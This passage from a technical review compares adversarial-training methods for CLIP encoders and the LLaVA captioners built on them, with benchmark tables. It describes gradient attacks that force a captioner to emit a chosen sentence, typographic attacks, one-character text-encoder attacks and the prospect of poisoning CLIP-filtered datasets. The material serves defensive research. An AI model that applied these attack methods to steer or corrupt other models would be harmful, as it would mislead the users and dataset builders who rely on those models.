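The earliest method for making a finished CLIP robust is TeCoA, from Mao, Geng and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness for Large-Scale Models*. According to *Navigating the Trade-off* (2025), standard adversarial training destroys CLIP's zero-shot ability because it breaks the match between image vectors and text vectors. TeCoA therefore keeps the text encoder in the loss. It turns each of ImageNet's class names into a text such as "a photo of a dog" and trains the image encoder $f$ to match an altered picture to the text of its class:

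$$L_{\text{TeCoA}}=-\log\frac{e^{\cos(f(x+\delta),\,g(t_y))}}{\sum_{k}e^{\cos(f(x+\delta),\,g(t_k))}},$$

where $g$ is the fixed text encoder, $t_k$ is the text for class $k$, and $y$ is the correct class. Accuracy under attack rose by more than 31 percentage points on average over ImageNet and 15 other datasets.

Schlarmann and colleagues found two faults in this loss. It uses only ImageNet's class texts, so training can distort the features of anything those classes do not cover. It also does not depend on the length of the image vector. The vectors (3, 4) and (6, 8) have the same cosine similarity to every text, but they are different inputs to LLaVA's language model, which receives the actual numbers.

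Their own method, FARE, uses no labels or texts. It trains the encoder to give an altered picture the features that the original encoder, $f_0$, gave the unaltered one:

$$L_{\text{FARE}}=\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty\le\varepsilon}\lVert f(x+\delta)-f_0(x)\rVert_2^2.$$

This reverses the feature attacks on captioners, which move a picture's features towards those of another picture. Because δ = 0 is one of the allowed changes, a low loss also keeps the features of unaltered pictures close to the originals. A developer can therefore swap the new encoder into LLaVA without retraining the language model. Schlarmann and colleagues proved that the similarity between a picture and any text $t$ can change only slightly if the features do:

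$$\big|\cos(f(x),g(t))-\cos(f_0(x),g(t))\big|\le\frac{2}{\lVert f_0(x)\rVert_2}\,\lVert f(x)-f_0(x)\rVert_2.$$

If the original vector has length 10 and training moves it by 0.5, for instance, no similarity changes by more than 0.1.

The table gives LLaVA's CIDEr scores on COCO with five versions of the encoder. The attacks had full access to the model.

| Encoder | Unaltered | 2/255 | 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
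| Ordinary CLIP | 115.5 | 4.0 | 3.1 |
| TeCoA, trained at 2/255 | 98.4 | 44.2 | 30.3 |
| FARE, trained at 2/255 | 109.9 | 53.6 | 31.0 |
| TeCoA, trained at 4/255 | 88.3 | 50.9 | 35.3 |
| FARE, trained at 4/255 | 102.4 | 57.1 | 40.9 |

Most of LLaVA's total collapse comes from the encoder, since that was the only part that changed. But even the best version lost 60% of its score at a perturbation size of 4/255.

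Adversarial training made it much harder to force a model to produce a chosen sentence. Schlarmann and colleagues tried six target sentences on 25 pictures each, with 10,000 attack iterations per picture. Ordinary LLaVA produced the target in all 150 attempts at both limits on pixel changes. With either encoder adversarially trained at 4/255, LLaVA never produced it. Zero successes in 150 attempts are still compatible with a true success rate of up to about 2%, and the paper's claim that such attacks are "no longer possible" applies only to pixel changes of the sizes tested.

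The same experiments show how much a shared encoder helps an attacker. Pictures altered to fool OpenFlamingo reduced LLaVA's score to 25.5, although the two have different language models. With the FARE encoder trained at 2/255, LLaVA scored 115.9 on the same pictures. But the attack had targeted the old encoder, so this result doesn't show how LLaVA would perform against an attacker who knew about the replacement.

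### What robustness costs

Ilyas and colleagues argued that classifiers rely on faint patterns that carry real information. If so, an encoder that learns to ignore those patterns should lose some accuracy. FARE at 4/255 lowered LLaVA's CIDEr on ordinary photographs from 115.5 to 102.4. The loss was proportionally greater on TextVQA, which asks about words visible in a picture. Accuracy there fell from 37.1% to 27.6% with FARE and to 20.7% with TeCoA. Someone who uses a captioner to check medicine labels might reasonably prefer the original model because it reads text more accurately, even though it is easier to attack.

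LLaVA also became more likely to report objects that were not there. On POPE, a test for such hallucinations, its score fell from 84.5 to 76.3 with FARE and 72.2 with TeCoA. In zero-shot classification, accuracy fell most on subjects unlike those in ImageNet. With both methods trained at 4/255, CLIP's accuracy dropped from 62.6% to 18.3% on satellite images with FARE, and from 77.9% to 37.9% on car models with TeCoA.

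Making a model resistant to computed perturbations can reduce its distributional robustness. Zeyu Wang and colleagues measured accuracy on ObjectNet, which has unusual backgrounds and viewpoints, at 68.9% for ordinary CLIP, 43.9% with FARE and 39.6% with TeCoA. *Beyond Standard Benchmarks* (2026) tested models on natural variation in classification, segmentation and question answering, and also found that robust CLIP did worse than ordinary CLIP in most cases.

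### Adversarial training on web pairs from the start

Zeyu Wang and colleagues suspected that these losses came from the encoder overfitting to the small dataset. They trained a new image encoder, ΔCLIP, adversarially from the start on DataComp-1B, a collection of about a billion image-text pairs from the web. At every step, the attack altered a batch of images to make the model match them with the wrong captions, and the model then learned to match them correctly. The text encoder had been trained separately on unaltered data, and its weights stayed fixed.

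To keep the cost manageable, they began with pictures 112 pixels wide, which contain a quarter as many pixels as CLIP's usual 224-pixel input.

| Stage | Picture width in pixels | Pictures processed | Attack rounds | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 112 | 5.12 billion | 2 | 4/255 |
| 2 | 224 | 512 million | 3 | 4/255 |
| 3 | 336 | 128 million | 4 | 8/255 |

Training took about a week on a cluster of Google's TPU chips. It used more than 2,000 times as many pictures as FARE's two passes through ImageNet.

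Under attack at 4/255, ΔCLIP kept 60.0% zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 42.5% for TeCoA, 35.4% for FARE and 0% for ordinary CLIP. The gap was much wider for recognizing car models, where ΔCLIP scored 88.0% and FARE 12.7%. On satellite images, however, ΔCLIP scored 5.0%, below FARE's 11.1%.

The researchers built a captioner called ΔLLaVA by attaching ΔCLIP to a language model in the usual way. For a second version, Δ²LLaVA, they also used adversarial training when teaching the model to follow instructions. The attack altered each picture to make the model predict the wrong next word, and the model learned to predict the right one anyway. When they tried this training with ordinary CLIP as the encoder, the model failed completely.

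The table gives CIDEr scores on COCO. The scores under attack come from 500 photographs chosen separately from those in the FARE study, so they are not directly comparable with that study's scores.

| Captioner | Unaltered | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA with ordinary CLIP | 121.7 | 4.4 | 2.6 |
| LLaVA with TeCoA, trained at 4/255 | 94.0 | 41.1 | 25.0 |
| LLaVA with FARE, trained at 4/255 | 106.8 | 52.8 | 30.4 |
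| ΔLLaVA | 120.1 | 100.1 | 76.4 |
| Δ²LLaVA, tuned at 4/255 | 116.6 | 104.4 | 79.8 |
| Δ²LLaVA, tuned at 8/255 | 108.6 | 95.4 | 81.3 |

ΔLLaVA kept 83% of its score with perturbations of 4/255, compared with 49% for LLaVA with FARE and less than 4% for ordinary LLaVA. ΔLLaVA learned from web-scale image-text pairs and has an image encoder and a decoder, so neither that training data nor that design makes the weakness inevitable.

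The experiments don't establish that the extra web data caused ΔCLIP's improvement over FARE, because none of them changed only the amount of data. ΔCLIP also has a larger encoder, and Zeyu Wang and colleagues gave it larger images. Half of its training captions were machine-written replacements for the web text, and its training added a captioning loss, which early experiments had suggested improved robustness. Any of these differences could account for part of the gain, as could the length of the training or the larger budget in its last stage.

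In *Robustness in Both Domains* (2025), Abad Rocamora, Schlarmann and colleagues applied FARE to ViT-H/14, an encoder in ΔCLIP's size class, and found that the method remains effective. Comparing that encoder with ΔCLIP inside the same captioner would reduce the problem of size, but not the other problems. To isolate the effect of the data, researchers would need to repeat ΔCLIP's training on a small sample of DataComp-1B for the same number of steps.

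The larger encoder may also make up for some of the performance lost in gaining robustness. Zeyu Wang and colleagues describe that loss as little to none, and ΔLLaVA did score nearly as well as LLaVA on ordinary photographs. But it scored slightly lower than an ordinary LLaVA that used pictures of the same size on all seven of their tests of visual reasoning and hallucination. On VizWiz, a set of questions that visually impaired people asked about their own photographs, ΔLLaVA scored 52.2 and the ordinary LLaVA scored 54.1. An ordinarily trained encoder as large as ΔCLIP might have done even better.

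### Larger budgets and other attacks

ΔLLaVA's score was more than a third lower at 8/255 than on unaltered photographs. Zeyu Wang and colleagues also ran a targeted test at 16/255, the budget M-Attack used against commercial models. They tried six target sentences on ten pictures each, with 5,000 rounds per picture. The CIDEr scores measure how well the captions still described the pictures.

| Captioner | Target sentence produced | CIDEr |
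|---|---|---|
| LLaVA with ordinary CLIP | 100% | 0.7 |
| LLaVA with FARE | 65.0% | 8.0 |
| ΔLLaVA | 55.0% | 18.3 |
| LLaVA with TeCoA | 26.7% | 21.9 |
| Δ²LLaVA, tuned at 4/255 | 20.0% | 41.2 |
| Δ²LLaVA, tuned at 8/255 | 3.3% | 37.0 |

Even with a robust encoder, an attacker could dictate ΔLLaVA's caption more than half the time. The second stage of adversarial training cut this to 2 attempts in 60. That stage trained the language model and, more slowly, the encoder, so either could explain the improvement. Even when the attacker failed to dictate the caption, it was often wrong. Zeyu Wang and colleagues suggest that TeCoA resisted better than ΔLLaVA because its captions depend less on the picture. The scores give this some support. If forced captions score close to zero, the remaining captions averaged about 30 for TeCoA and 40 for ΔLLaVA.

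The successful perturbations also looked different. Those against ordinary LLaVA resembled faint noise even at a large budget, while those against Δ²LLaVA at 16/255 showed parts of the target sentence as writing in the image. Training had removed the model's vulnerability to invisible perturbations, and the search had apparently found a typographic attack instead.

All of these tests used gradients and limited the change to each pixel value. The researchers did not test ΔCLIP against CaptionFool's patches, handwritten notes or altered lighting, which can change pixels by far more than 8/255. They also did not test it against poisoning. The method offers no obvious protection there, because its loss teaches the model to match an altered picture with whatever caption the dataset supplies, including a planted one.

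### Noisy web pairs against clean labels

A smaller experiment comes closer to testing the data itself. In *Finetune Like You Pretrain*, Xing, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a pretrained CLIP on one million image-text pairs drawn at random from LAION-400M, slightly fewer images than ImageNet contains. Their method, AdvFLYP, uses CLIP's own contrastive loss. A fuller version also penalizes image vectors and predicted matches that move too far from their usual values, because badly matched web text can distort the features.

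They compared it with methods trained on ImageNet, using the same small CLIP encoder and a training budget of 1/255. PMG-AFT and TGA-ZSR are both versions of TeCoA. PMG-AFT keeps predictions close to the original model's, and TGA-ZSR guides which areas of the picture the encoder attends to. The table gives average zero-shot accuracy on 14 datasets. AutoAttack is a standard combination of strong attacks.

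| Method | Training data | Unaltered | PGD, 1/255 | AutoAttack, 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CLIP | – | 62.0% | 3.1% | 0.05% |
| FARE | ImageNet | 59.5% | 21.9% | 21.0% |
| TeCoA | ImageNet | 51.4% | 33.8% | 32.2% |
| PMG-AFT | ImageNet | 54.3% | 35.9% | 33.9% |
| TGA-ZSR | ImageNet | 53.3% | 37.9% | 0.07% |
| AdvFLYP | Web pairs | 54.3% | 36.0% | 34.9% |
| AdvFLYP with both penalties | Web pairs | 55.8% | 39.2% | 37.7% |

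Training on noisy web pairs gave better results than training on carefully labelled photographs, which is some evidence that noise isn't what makes CLIP easy to perturb. However, the comparison changes the loss as well as the data. As a check, Xing and colleagues had a vision-language model write captions for ImageNet and trained on those with the contrastive loss. This beat the existing methods but not the web pairs, so the wider range of web pictures probably also helped. They also report that results improved steadily as they added more web pairs, as Schmidt and colleagues' theory predicts for adversarial training.

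TGA-ZSR had the best PGD result of the methods trained on ImageNet, but the stronger AutoAttack fooled it on almost every picture. Its training had probably made the gradients less useful to a simple attack without making the model much harder to fool. The ranking of FARE and TeCoA depends on the set-up. TeCoA was clearly more robust here, while Schlarmann and colleagues had found the two about equal with a larger encoder and more attack rounds during training. At 4/255, well beyond the training budget, no version of AdvFLYP kept more than 4.2% accuracy under AutoAttack.

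### Better captions and robust text encoders

Waseda and colleagues' work on caption quality helps explain why class texts are a poor guide for adversarial training. They used the cosine similarity between CLIP's vectors to measure what different attacks remove from ImageNet pictures.

| Attack used in training | Similarity to the class text | Similarity to a detailed caption |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.285 | 0.313 |
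| TeCoA | 0.120 | 0.203 |
| FARE | 0.170 | 0.157 |
| Captions and features combined | 0.171 | 0.091 |

TeCoA's attack mostly hides the labelled object and leaves much of the rest of the scene recognisable, so training on it does less to make the encoder robust to changes in the rest. The attack that combines captions and features disturbs more of what a caption would mention. Training on this combined attack also preserved more of CLIP's accuracy on unaltered pictures from other datasets, averaging 51.6% compared with 43.3% for TeCoA.

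More recent methods also combine text with the original features. *Dual Adversarial Fine-tuning for Enhancing Robustness of Large Vision Language Model* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trains the encoder to match an altered picture with its caption rather than with the most similar wrong caption in the batch, while a FARE-style loss preserves the original features. Wang, Zhang and colleagues report better results than earlier methods for both captioning and classification. In one example at 2/255, LLaVA with FARE described a construction crane as a giraffe, while their version correctly described a crane lifting concrete. Waseda and colleagues had already used descriptive captions in adversarial training in 2025, although Wang, Zhang and colleagues present their method as the first to do so. *Textual Response-Aware Guidance for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness of Vision-Language Models*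 (2026) uses the original text encoder to determine how each picture's features may move.

Abad Rocamora and colleagues applied FARE's idea to CLIP's text encoder. Their attack tries replacing the character at each of 50 random positions in a sentence, picks the position where this changes the features most, and tries 50 random characters there. They then train the encoder to give the altered sentence the same features as the original. When the encoder was used to classify news articles by topic, accuracy after a one-character attack rose from 44.5% to 63.3%.

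This does not protect a captioner like LLaVA, which does not use CLIP's text encoder. It could help when dataset builders use CLIP scores to choose training pairs, because an attacker might raise a false pair's score by altering its caption instead of its picture. Abad Rocamora and colleagues tested classification, image search and image generation, but not dataset filtering.
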